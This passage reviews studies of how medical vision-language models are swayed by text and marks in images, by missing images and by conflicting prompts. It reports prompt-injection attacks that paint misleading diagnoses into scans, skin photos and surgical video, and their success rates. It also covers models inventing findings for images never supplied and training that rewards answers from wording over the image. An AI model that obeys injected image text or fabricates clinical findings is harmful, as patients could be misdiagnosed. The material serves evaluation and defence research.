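The evidence on how models read text in images comes from general-purpose VLMs. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) looks for heads that specialise in optical character recognition (OCR). A head qualified if its OCR score exceeded 0.1 both on average and in at least 10% of 1,200 test cases. The paper describes these heads as distinct from "retrieval heads", which find and copy information from ordinary text.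 *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) instead reports that the two kinds overlap in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, and that further training for OCR mostly changes how strongly the existing heads act. If so, these models process words in an image partly with the same heads they use for words in the prompt.

*Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on original images and on copies with the text painted out. In Phi-4 and InternVL3.5, the text had its largest effect in the first 6% to 25% of the language model's layers, and in Qwen3-VL about halfway through. The experiments didn't include MedGemma, but text may also take effect early there because it passes its image tokens through a single connecting layer, as Phi-4 and InternVL do. Removing the text signal improved one Qwen model's object counting by up to 6.9 percentage points, which suggests that reading can interfere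 with other visual tasks.

### Contrastive encoders respond to the meaning too

General CLIP, a contrastive model, also responds to words in a picture. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, measured whether medical encoders do the same. They added misleading diagnostic text to photographs of skin lesions from a Brazilian collection and calculated how far each image's vector moved towards the vector of that text:

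capture = cos(Δ, p) − average of cos(Δ, c)

Here Δ is the image's vector with the text minus its vector without it, p is the vector of the added phrase, and c represents the vectors of unrelated phrases of similar length and style. The researchers first removed the component of these vectors that reflects the general separation between images and texts in the vector space. A capture of 0 means the text moved the image's vector no closer to the added phrase than to the unrelated ones.

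| Encoder and change to the image | Capture (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, misleading text | 0.37 (0.30 to 0.44) |
| PubMedCLIP, misleading text | 0.33 (0.26 to 0.40) |
| CLIP, misleading text | 0.27 (0.21 to 0.33) |
| Neutral text of the same size and position | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| BiomedCLIP, blur and compression | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |

The neutral text covered as much of the skin as the misleading text but had no clear effect, so the shift must come largely from what the words mean. Blur and compression moved BiomedCLIP's vectors almost as far as the misleading text (0.30 compared with 0.36), but not in the direction of the diagnosis. The two medical encoders had higher capture than CLIP, though three encoders are too few to conclude that medical training causes this.

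The effect depended on the height of the letters after resizing. It was close to zero below 6 pixels, rose sharply between 6 and 10 pixels, and then levelled off. A side marker 40 pixels high on an X-ray of 2,500 by 2,500 pixels would shrink to about 4 pixels in an encoder that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, 7 in MedSigLIP and 14 in MedGemma. If a similar threshold applied to these encoders, which nobody appears to have tested, MedGemma could read markers that are illegible to a lower-resolution encoder.

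Cropping an image around the lesion can have the same effect as raising the resolution. In one photograph, the letters were 2.6 pixels high after resizing the whole frame but 9.1 after cropping. Paul and colleagues used BiomedCLIP to find the five most similar reference photographs for each image. Text indicating a harmless lesion raised the share of non-cancer photographs among the five by 37 percentage points with cropped images and 10 with whole ones. However, cropping removed text at the edge of the photograph, so it can exclude irrelevant marks there while making those beside the lesion more influential.

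The misleading text also changed the answers of two generative models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med. On 344 test images, their average balanced accuracy fell from 74.1% to 38.4%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of cancers and the share of non-cancers classified correctly. Guessing would score 50%, so the models were following the text more often than the lesion. When they also received the similar photographs that BiomedCLIP had found using the crops, their balanced accuracy was 24.7%. They still stated an average confidence of 86%.

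### Ten models on brain MRI

In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on detecting whether a tumour was present in 600 brain MRI studies. They compared the original scans with versions containing misleading text that was either visible or undetectable to people. They also tested "immune prompting", a multi-stage, prompt-based defence. The table gives the median over the ten models.

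| Condition | Accuracy | Healthy scans classified as tumour | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 69% | 41% | – |
| Visible text | at most about 50% (inferred) | 100% | 97% |
| Text invisible to people | 43% | 84% | 57% |
| Invisible text, with the defence | 56% | 67% | 44% |

When the images contained visible text, all ten models classified every healthy scan as showing a tumour. Their accuracy therefore can't have exceeded the share of scans that did show a tumour. The original results (69% accuracy, 79% of tumours detected, 59% of healthy scans recognised) imply that this share was about half, though the estimate is approximate because it combines medians from different models.

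A warning in the prompt recovered half of the accuracy lost to invisible text. It was less successful at preventing false alarms. Their rate stayed well above the 41% for the original scans, and three models still flagged every healthy scan.

None of the ten models was validated for clinical diagnosis, and they flagged 41% of healthy scans even without added text. A model that recognises tumours more reliably might be harder to mislead. How its developers trained it to weigh written statements against the scan would still matter, because a real radiologist's note on an image often deserves more weight than a model's own reading.

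### Cancer images and surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, three for each of six image types: CT, MRI and ultrasound of the liver, photographs of melanoma, endoscopy, and microscope images of tissue. The table shows how often four models, which newer versions have since replaced, failed to report the cancer.

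| Model | Missed without misleading text | Missed with misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The effect of text in the image is less certain than these figures suggest, because they combine tests with text in the image itself, in an earlier image and in the prompt. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that misleading text in the prompt did more damage than changing the image. The reported success rates ranged from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for microscope images, but these differences are also uncertain because there were only three patients per image type. Every patient had cancer, so the study could detect missed cancers but not false alarms.

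Clusmann and colleagues also tried to prevent the errors by prompting the models to behave ethically, by having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and by combining the two. None of this worked for three of the models, but the ethical prompt reduced the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. A second copy is a weak check because it processes the same misleading image.

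Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They used 100 video clips and eight tasks, including detecting bleeding, polyps and objects left in the body. The table gives overall accuracy by how long the misleading text was visible.

| Model | No text | Briefly, at the start | Briefly, at the end | Part of the clip | Whole clip |
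|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |

Accuracy fell further when the text was visible for longer. The condition in the last column is the closest to an X-ray, where any burned-in text is always visible.

The bleeding test used ten clips with bleeding and ten without. Text that denied the bleeding lowered Qwen's accuracy on the clips with bleeding from 100% to 42%, and text that asserted bleeding lowered its accuracy on the clips without it from 70% to 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 77% on the clips with bleeding and from 90% to 67% on those without. Both models' answers shifted toward what the text claimed, so the effect wasn't just a greater tendency to report bleeding.

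Zhang and colleagues also prompted the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before answering. These descriptions were less accurate when misleading text was present, and the researchers conclude that the text disrupts perception, not just the final decision. The descriptions can't establish this, because a model already influenced by "no bleeding" can write descriptions that fit that answer, whatever information its image features contain. Reasoning in steps didn't consistently help. It raised Qwen's accuracy with misleading text from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

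### Arrows and labels in exam questions

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the text to mislead a model. Text can also mislead by accident, as it did on real tissue slides in work by Clusmann's group, which Paul and colleagues cite. But most marks in medical images are meant to help, and few name a diagnosis.

For MedQA-MM, Wang and colleagues looked for such marks in 7,706 medical exam questions with 13,940 images. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 did most of the screening. They found leftover text in 5,645 images and drawn marks or overlays in 4,970. These counts show only how common the marks are. To find text that gives away the answer, the researchers narrowed the set in steps:

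- 4,122 questions had text in an image.
- In 172 of them, this text overlapped with the correct answer.
- In 65, it revealed the answer or strongly suggested it.
- In 15, editing could remove it without spoiling the question.

Text that reveals the answer affected fewer than 1% of the questions. The researchers could repair so few of these questions that they didn't measure how scores changed without the text.

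One study measured the effect of arrows, circles and similar marks. It selected marks that pointed directly at the finding needed for the answer but weren't essential to the question. Software then removed each mark, and a further check rejected edits that left traces or altered the medical content. This produced 200 pairs of images, each with a marked and an unmarked version, and the study tested each model ten times on every pair. Medical experts reviewed 46 of the edits and judged 45 valid.

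The second column of the table shows the change in accuracy when the marks were removed. The third shows how many points each model gained from having the image at all, calculated from the published results for all 7,706 questions.

| Model | Change without the mark | Gain from the image |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | −0.05 points | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.05 points | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.40 points | 4.0 points |
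| Qwen3-VL-30B | −1.50 points | 4.8 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −3.55 points | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −3.75 points | 9.7 points |

The largest change was Qwen3.5-35B's loss of 3.75 points without the marks, which amounts to only seven or eight of the 200 questions. The loss looks larger next to the 9.7 points the model gained from having the image at all, but the two figures come from different sets of questions, so we can't simply divide one by the other.

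As in the noise tests, MedGemma's tiny loss could mean that it performed well without the mark or that it made little use of the image. GPT-5.4 lost equally little but gained much more from images, so the first explanation is more plausible for GPT-5.4.

Models often mentioned a mark without needing it. The two MedGemma configurations in this test referred to the mark in 41.4% of their answers, yet their average accuracy rose by 0.23 points when the mark was removed. Wang and colleagues therefore also counted the cases where a model used the mark and answered correctly with it but wrongly without it. These cases made up 4.9% of the answers that used the mark for MedGemma and 13.8% for the Qwen3.5 models. Some of them must be due to chance, because the models' answers vary between runs and the measure ignores changes from wrong to right. GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer had used the mark,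 including answers by models from its own family.

The test did not include calipers, the crosses or lines that show where someone measured a lesion. It also did not measure the effect of view markers such as "AP" and "PA", the word "PORTABLE" or a scanner maker's name. The best evidence about that text comes from the earlier studies of CNNs and hospital data. A model that can read could easily use a printed brand name to exploit differences like the one between PadChest's two makes of scanner.

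### An attention head that responds to corner text

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for the part of a network that responds to writing on chest X-rays. They tested a vision transformer, an image network, trained on everyday photographs. It had no language model, so their results concern text as a visual pattern, not as language.

On one X-ray, one of the network's 144 attention heads placed 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch that contained text. An even spread would have given each patch 0.5%. In 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays (62%), the head's average attention to the top left corner was more than twice its average attention to the centre. The same was true of 79% of 200 NIH images.

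The researchers then filled the corner with texture from the surrounding area. In the 123 affected images, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average, while in the other 77 it hardly changed. This is good evidence that something in the corner draws the head's attention, though probably not the text as such, because a plain grey patch drew it too. Muhumuza and Kalenzi call the head a detector of contrast in the corner.

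They also tested whether the head influences diagnoses, using a version of the network trained on CheXpert. Disabling the head changed the prediction for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Disabling two other heads as well raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. If the head passed on a shortcut based on the text, predictions should have changed more often for the affected images than for the others.

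Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, so the shortcut remains and standard tests can't detect it. That is possible, but the simpler explanation is that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the text. Their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Removing the text and recording the diagnosis would have been a more direct test, since it takes the information away from every head at once. They did remove the text, but only to measure attention.

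### When is a mark legitimate evidence?

A model needs the side marker for some answers. The left side of a chest X-ray normally shows the patient's right side, but someone may have flipped the image, and in a few people the heart lies on the right. A model that names the side of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) should therefore use the "L" or "R". But the letter contains no information about whether the lung has collapsed, so removing it should make the model less certain about the side without changing the predicted probability of pneumothorax. The COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues tested failed this requirement, because swapping the markers greatly changed their predicted odds of disease.

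The same distinction applies to other marks. The table lists a proper use and a shortcut for each.

| Mark | Proper use | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| "L" or "R" | Naming the side | Raising the probability of disease |
| "AP" (beam enters from the front) | Allowing for a heart that looks larger than it is | Predicting pneumonia because AP images often show sicker patients |
| "PORTABLE" | Allowing for a poorer image | Predicting severe illness |
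| Arrow | Finding the area a question asks about | Reporting disease because someone pointed there |
| Calipers | Reporting a lesion's size | Predicting cancer because someone measured it |
| Scanner maker's name | Adjusting for known differences between machines | Predicting disease from that machine's usual patients |

Wang and colleagues add that an arrow on an image can be a useful cue when a model assists a doctor but an invalid one in a test of whether the model can find disease unaided. They treat text as harmless if it shows the correct answer and several wrong ones equally clearly, because it then doesn't reveal which answer is correct.

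"PORTABLE" is the hardest case, because patients who need a bedside X-ray really are more likely to be seriously ill. One could argue that a model should use this information, as a doctor would, but the doctor already knows where the patient is and can end up counting the location twice. Suppose a doctor who knows the patient is on the ward puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, and the X-ray shows a shadow that is four times as common with pneumonia as without it. The shadow raises the chance to 63%. If the model also triples the odds because of the word "PORTABLE", and the doctor treats its output as evidence from the lungs alone, the estimate rises to 84%.

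The model's output would be less misleading if it separated what the lungs show from what the marks suggest. Hiding all writing before the model processes the image would prevent double counting of this evidence, but would also remove the letter the model needs to name the correct side.

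## How much of an answer comes from the image at all?

A model that does not use the image can appear robust to spurious cues, and the tests with noise and arrows did not rule this out for MedGemma. A stable answer is evidence of robustness only if the answer would change when the signs of disease change.

Benchmarks have a related problem, because some questions give away their answers. One question in the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a public quiz, shows a rash under ultraviolet light. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, answered it correctly without the photograph. The wording was enough because the correct answer, erythrasma, is the skin infection that doctors identify with ultraviolet light.

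Questions that a model can answer from the wording alone can't reveal a shortcut in how it uses the image. Suppose the wording gives away the answers to 75 of a benchmark's 100 questions, and a drain visible in the image misleads the model on 5 of the other 25. The score falls by only 5 points, although the drain causes errors on a fifth of the questions that require the image.

### Describing images that don't exist

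In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as which fracture an X-ray shows, without attaching any image. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty, and used GPT-5 to classify the answers. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (since replaced by newer versions), produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. Adding a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

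Some of the answers would be dangerous in a hospital. Without being given an image, GPT-5 wrote a structured report of a normal chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke in a particular artery's territory from a nonexistent brain MRI.

The researchers also prompted Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for each of five image types to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. Diseases outnumbered normal results and refusals combined, and included urgent ones such as heart attack and melanoma. The prompts stated that an image was attached, though none was, so the test partly measures whether a model contradicts its user. But a failed upload could produce the same prompt, and the resulting diagnosis would come entirely from the text prior.

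### Scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then ran existing benchmarks with and without the images. They divided a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. The score averaged 70% to 80% for four leading models over six benchmarks. It ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical ones near the top of that range.

The table gives results for three of the models on two medical benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM (difficult exam questions) and MicroVQA (questions about microscope images). The accuracies without images follow from the published counts of correct answers. The last column covers only the questions that remain after a filter described below.

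| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

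These models clearly get many answers from the text, but the mirage score exaggerates how many because it doesn't correct for guessing. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time. GPT-5.1's mirage score on MedXpertQA-MM is 67%, but only 52% of its advantage over guessing remains without images. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share is 31%. The distortion is worse for yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them would also have a mirage score of 67%.

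In counts reported by Asadi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gained more points from images than it scored without them on two benchmarks. It scored 37.9% without images on MedXpertQA-MM and gained 39.9 points with them, and on MicroVQA it scored 32.1% and gained 36.7. This contradicts the paper's statement that accuracy without images was greater than the gain from images for every model and benchmark. The counts may come from a different run, but they suggest that this model depends on images more than the paper's summary implies.

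The filter, called B-Clean, tests every model without images and removes each question that at least one model answered correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. For the three models in the table, the filter left 514 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of the 1,042 in MicroVQA.

Some of the removed questions could not be answered from the text alone. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and the filter would remove them. The filter also keeps questions whose text points to a wrong answer. A model that repeats its text-based answers scores zero on these, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on MicroVQA.

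The researchers say the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. Even that comparison is imprecise. For example, GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on the filtered MedXpertQA-MM by only 2 points, or about ten questions.

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a small language model (3 billion parameters) that can't process images, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark with the images removed. On the benchmark's private test questions, it beat all the leading VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with radiologists doesn't measure radiological skill, because the model had trained on the benchmark's style of question and the radiologists presumably hadn't. The result does show that a high score on ReXVQA isn't evidence that a model used the X-ray.

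The wording of a test without images can also affect the score. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in a different mode when it treats an image as present, but they acknowledge that they didn't study the internal mechanism. The extra instruction may instead have made the model's answers more cautious. In either case, a baseline that asks for guesses can underestimate how much a model gets from the text.

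### A cat in place of the X-ray

Removing an image also has a more basic flaw, which Lotfinia and colleagues demonstrate with 1,852 yes-or-no questions about whether a finding is present. They replaced every X-ray with random noise or with the same photograph of a cat. Gemma 4 declined to answer most of the questions when shown the cat, usually because the image showed no chest. Whenever MedGemma 1.5, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 answered, they answered "no".

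A model that always answers "no" would be right 40.5% of the time here, because that is how often "no" is the correct answer. On a benchmark where 80% of the patients are healthy, the same model would score 80% and seem not to need X-rays. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on the model's default answer and the mix of patients, as well as on how the model uses a real X-ray.

Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this by replacing the X-ray with another patient's. In addition to the same-label swap described earlier, they use an opposite-label swap, after which a model that answered correctly should change its answer. They take the share of correct answers that changed after the opposite-label swap and subtract the share that changed after the same-label swap. The difference is 0 percentage points for a model that uses only the question and 100 for a perfect one.

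The table gives the results for all eight systems, two of which are language models that received no image. RAD-DINO received no text because it is an image encoder, and the researchers added a simple classifier to it for each finding. The last column is balanced accuracy on questions that can't be answered without the X-ray.

| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Difference | Balanced accuracy |
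|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO, image only | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 | 66.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 | 63.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 | 61.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 0% | 0% | 0 | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, text only | 0% | 0% | 0 | 43.3% |

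LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral Small 4 changed some answers when the X-ray was swapped, but about as often when the new X-ray had the same label as when it had a different one. The other three VLMs used the image. Repeating the swaps on CheXpert led to the same conclusion about every system.

MedGemma 1.5 kept nearly half of its correct answers after the swap had made them wrong. RAD-DINO kept 40.5% of its correct answers without receiving any text, so the text can't fully explain this. Much of the problem must be that these systems often fail to detect whether the finding is present. Their use of the image also varies greatly by finding. The four systems that use the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers for pneumonia and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus), but three of the four changed less than 6% for atelectasis.

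A model that passes this test may still rely on spurious cues. The two patients differ in more than the finding, and Lotfinia and colleagues note that an answer may depend on devices or acquisition traces that accompany the finding. One of their checks suggests that this happens. On the 680 questions where both replacement X-rays had the same view as the original, the difference for the four systems that use the image ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on all the questions. The systems may partly be detecting the view rather than the disease, since X-rays taken from the front often show sicker patients. The difference may also be smaller because this set contains a harder mix of findings.

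### What the score of a text-only model reveals

The text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, some of which are about sentences from reports. It outscored LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral Small 4 (46.6%), and was only 3 points below MedGemma 1.5, which had the X-rays. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. The text-only version answered "yes" to nearly everything and scored 91.8%, 4.5 points above Gemma 4.

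When the answer depended on the X-ray, MedGemma 1.5 scored 4.6 points higher than the text-only model, and Gemma 4 scored 10.4 points higher than the text-only model. These margins estimate the image's contribution better than the overall scores do.

The same problem can distort comparisons with doctors. Two radiologists and the eight systems answered questions about 200 patients, half of whom had the finding. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems between 50% and 73%. On another set of 80 patients, all of whom had the finding, three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% because it always answers "yes". A claim that a model matches radiologists therefore means little if the test includes no patients without the finding.

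Confidence doesn't show which answers depend on the image either. MedGemma 1.5's average confidence was 95.0% for correct answers that changed when the researchers covered the marked disease and 99.7% for those that didn't. This difference is unsurprising, because answers the model is less sure of are easier to change, but it means a hospital can't treat high confidence as a sign that the model used the right evidence.

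### When the text and the image disagree

A model may use an X-ray when it has no other information, yet neglect it when the prompt includes a patient's history. Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-4V Turbo answered 37% of 945 Image Challenge cases correctly with only the image, 48% with only the text and 63% with both. Readers who took the quiz scored 49%. The researchers counted refusals as errors, so the text-only score would probably have been higher if the model had always answered.

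They then took 348 cases that the model had answered correctly from the image alone and added misleading text. Accuracy fell to 27% when the prompt included a wrong suggestion from an invented colleague, and to 6.8% when it included an invented patient history that fitted another disease. Accuracy would have fallen somewhat even without the misleading text, because the cases were selected for correct answers and the model's answers varied between runs. But the model chose the colleague's suggestion in 68% of cases, far more than random variation would produce.

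Buckley and colleagues also report that longer text helped the models but not the human readers. But the cases with long text were different from those with short text and may have been harder, so this result doesn't show that doctors make little use of text.

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* tests newer models on 1,000 MIMIC-CXR cases, in which each model classified the patient's X-ray as normal or abnormal. The researchers swapped either the text or the image for that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. They scored every answer against the original patient's diagnosis.

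| Model | Both correct | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% |
| Qwen-2 VL | 81% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 20% | 78% | 78% |
| MedGemma | 76% | 28% | 72% | 81% |

A model that ignored the image and classified 83% of the texts correctly would score 83% with a swapped image and 17% with a swapped text, because a swapped text would lead it to the right answer only when it misread the text. GPT-5 scored 82% and 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 82% and 17%, so the image had almost no effect on their accuracy when this text was in the prompt. For MedGemma, the same calculation gives 19% with swapped text, but it scored 28%, so the image may have influenced it somewhat more. But MedGemma was also 5 points more accurate without the image than with it.

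How worrying this is depends on what the text contained. The paper describes the text in some places as the patient's history and in others as the radiologist's report. A report often states the diagnosis, so it is reasonable for a model to rely on it. *Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning* reports an average AUROC of 0.9955 for predicting chest X-ray labels from text alone and warns that the text may have included the diagnosis.

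Trusting the text may have been the best policy for these models. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text alone and 67% from the image alone. If the two kinds of error are independent, then when the two answers disagree, the text is right with odds of (0.83 × 0.33) to (0.17 × 0.67), or about 71% of the time. A model with only these two answers to go on should therefore always follow the text. That policy scores badly in the experiment because every swapped text is wrong. A better model would still follow the image over the text when the image was unmistakable, but the results suggest that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever did.

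In another test in the same study, the researchers added up to five invented reports about unrelated examinations, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI, which should not affect the answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% and MedGemma's from 84% to 80%, but MedGemma 1.5's fell from 85% to 71%. The irrelevant reports therefore affected the newer MedGemma more than the older one, although the newer model was slightly more accurate without them.

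The wording of the prompt mattered too. The researchers wrote four versions with the same meaning and measured agreement between the answers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the experiment with swapped inputs, kappa was 0.65 for MedGemma, 0.42 for MedGemma 1.5 and 0.75 for GPT-5. Qwen-2 VL had the highest kappa, 0.80, but did no better than guessing when given only the image. A model can therefore give consistent answers across prompts, or stable answers under noise, while barely using the image.

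These conflicts resemble tests in which an image contradicts general knowledge, such as a picture of a blue strawberry. Lotfinia and colleagues describe work on such images in which the models' internal predictions first followed general knowledge and shifted towards the image only in the middle and later layers. A model may need to make a similar correction when an X-ray contradicts the patient's history.

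### Rewarding right answers

Training can increase a model's accuracy while reducing its use of the image. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the right answer, so a model can get as much reward from exploiting the wording of questions as from interpreting images.

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* with three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning on medical text questions, and one trained the same way on questions with images. Training on image questions raised accuracy slightly but made the answers less likely to change when the image was shuffled. The overall figures match those given earlier from *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, by some of the same researchers, so the two papers seem to report the same experiment.

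The clearest example is PMC-VQA, a collection of questions about figures from medical papers. The researchers' third model had learned from the collection's training questions. The table shows accuracy on 100 of the test questions.

| Model | Real image | Grey image | Gain from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 29% | 21 points |
| Trained on image questions | 57% | 48% | 9 points |

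Accuracy rose by 7 points with the real image but by 19 points with a plain grey one. The model had apparently learned a good deal about which answers tend to be right, which it could use without an image. The exact sizes are uncertain because the test had 100 questions. On VQA-RAD, by contrast, the gain from the image rose from 10 to 19 points.

Unlike the earlier paper, *Beyond Accuracy* describes a shuffled image as another image chosen at random from the same collection, rather than the original with its patches rearranged.

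The choice of replacement image affects what an unchanged answer means. Zafar and colleagues write that 60.2% of the trained model's answers don't depend on the image at all, because they stayed the same when the image was replaced. But if the replacement was another patient's image, many of those answers should have stayed the same. For instance, if neither patient has a pneumothorax, "no" is right for both. The opposite-label swap avoids this ambiguity because the right answer always changes.

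They also report that the version trained on text questions scored 65% with the wrong image and 56% with the right one on PathVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the right image to 5 points better, so the difference could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the right image gave none of the three versions a detectable advantage on these 100 questions.

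A model's description of visual features isn't enough to establish that its answer depended on them. Between 68% and 74% of the responses contained statements about what the image showed, and in 38% to 43% of all responses the model made such a statement but gave the same answer after shuffling, though some of those answers should have stayed the same.

Google also used reinforcement learning to train MedGemma, but this experiment doesn't show whether it had the same effect there. Researchers could measure the combined effect of distillation and reinforcement learning by applying the opposite-label swap to the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of the 4-billion-parameter model.

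### Doctors use context too

Radiologists also use information from outside the image, including the patient's history, the reason for the examination and their knowledge of how common each disease is. Buckley and colleagues make this point and add that relying on such information can harm patients. They cite a case of tethered cord syndrome, a disorder of the spinal cord, in which doctors repeatedly overlooked the signs on an MRI scan because of its written interpretation.

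Doctors seem to gain more from images than these models do. In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, physicians' accuracy rose from about 40% with text alone to nearly 79% when they also had the images. GPT-4o's rose from about 71% to 85%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from roughly 60% to 67%. The models had less room to improve, so a fairer comparison is the share of text-only errors that the images removed, which was about 65% for the physicians, 48% for GPT-4o and 18% for Claude. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of images.

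Bayes' rule shows how the two sources should combine:

odds of disease after the image = odds from the context × likelihood ratio of the image

The likelihood ratio is how common the image's appearance is in patients with the disease, divided by how common it is in patients without it. Suppose a clear lung edge has a ratio of 50 for pneumothorax and a normal-looking lung has a ratio of 0.1. One patient's history suggests a 5% chance of pneumothorax, and another's suggests 40%. The table compares a model that combines the evidence correctly with one that uses only the history.

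| Chance from the history | Sound model, clear lung edge | Sound model, normal lung | History only, either image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 40% | 97% | 6% | 40% |

Both models give a higher probability to the patient with the more suspicious history, so researchers can't tell them apart by changing only the text. They have to keep the text fixed and change the signs of disease in the image. The sound model's odds then change by a factor of 500 (50 divided by 0.1) whichever history it receives, while the other model's odds don't change.

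*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* comes close to this test by swapping images, but it measures changes in the final answer rather than in the probability. An image could shift a model's probability without moving it across the threshold between "normal" and "abnormal". Recording the probabilities would reveal such shifts. Sorting the images by how obvious the disease is would show whether clear evidence influences the model more than faint evidence.

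Swapping whole images also swaps any chest drain, so a complete test would vary the history, the lung edge and the drain separately. In a sound model, a relevant history and the lung edge should both change the probability of pneumothorax. If the history already records that the patient has a drain, adding or erasing the drain in the image should leave the probability almost unchanged.

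## What reduces reliance on spurious cues, and what is checked before clinical use?

Developers can try to reduce a model's reliance on a spurious cue by changing the training data, the training procedure, the model's internal vectors or the way it generates an answer. Researchers have tested most of these methods on image classifiers or everyday photographs, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work on medical vision-language models such as MedGemma.

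Several of the studies report worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. For chest drains there are four groups: patients with and without a pneumothorax, each with and without a drain. A model that detects only drains misses every pneumothorax without a drain, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% even if its average accuracy is high.

### Reweighting the training data

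The most direct remedy is to make the drain useless for predicting the disease. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 show a pneumothorax, 200 show a drain, and 120 show both. If the two were independent, only 40 X-rays (20% of 200) would show both. Reweighting multiplies each X-ray's loss by the number expected in its group under independence, divided by the actual number. For X-rays showing both, this weight is 40/120, or one third.

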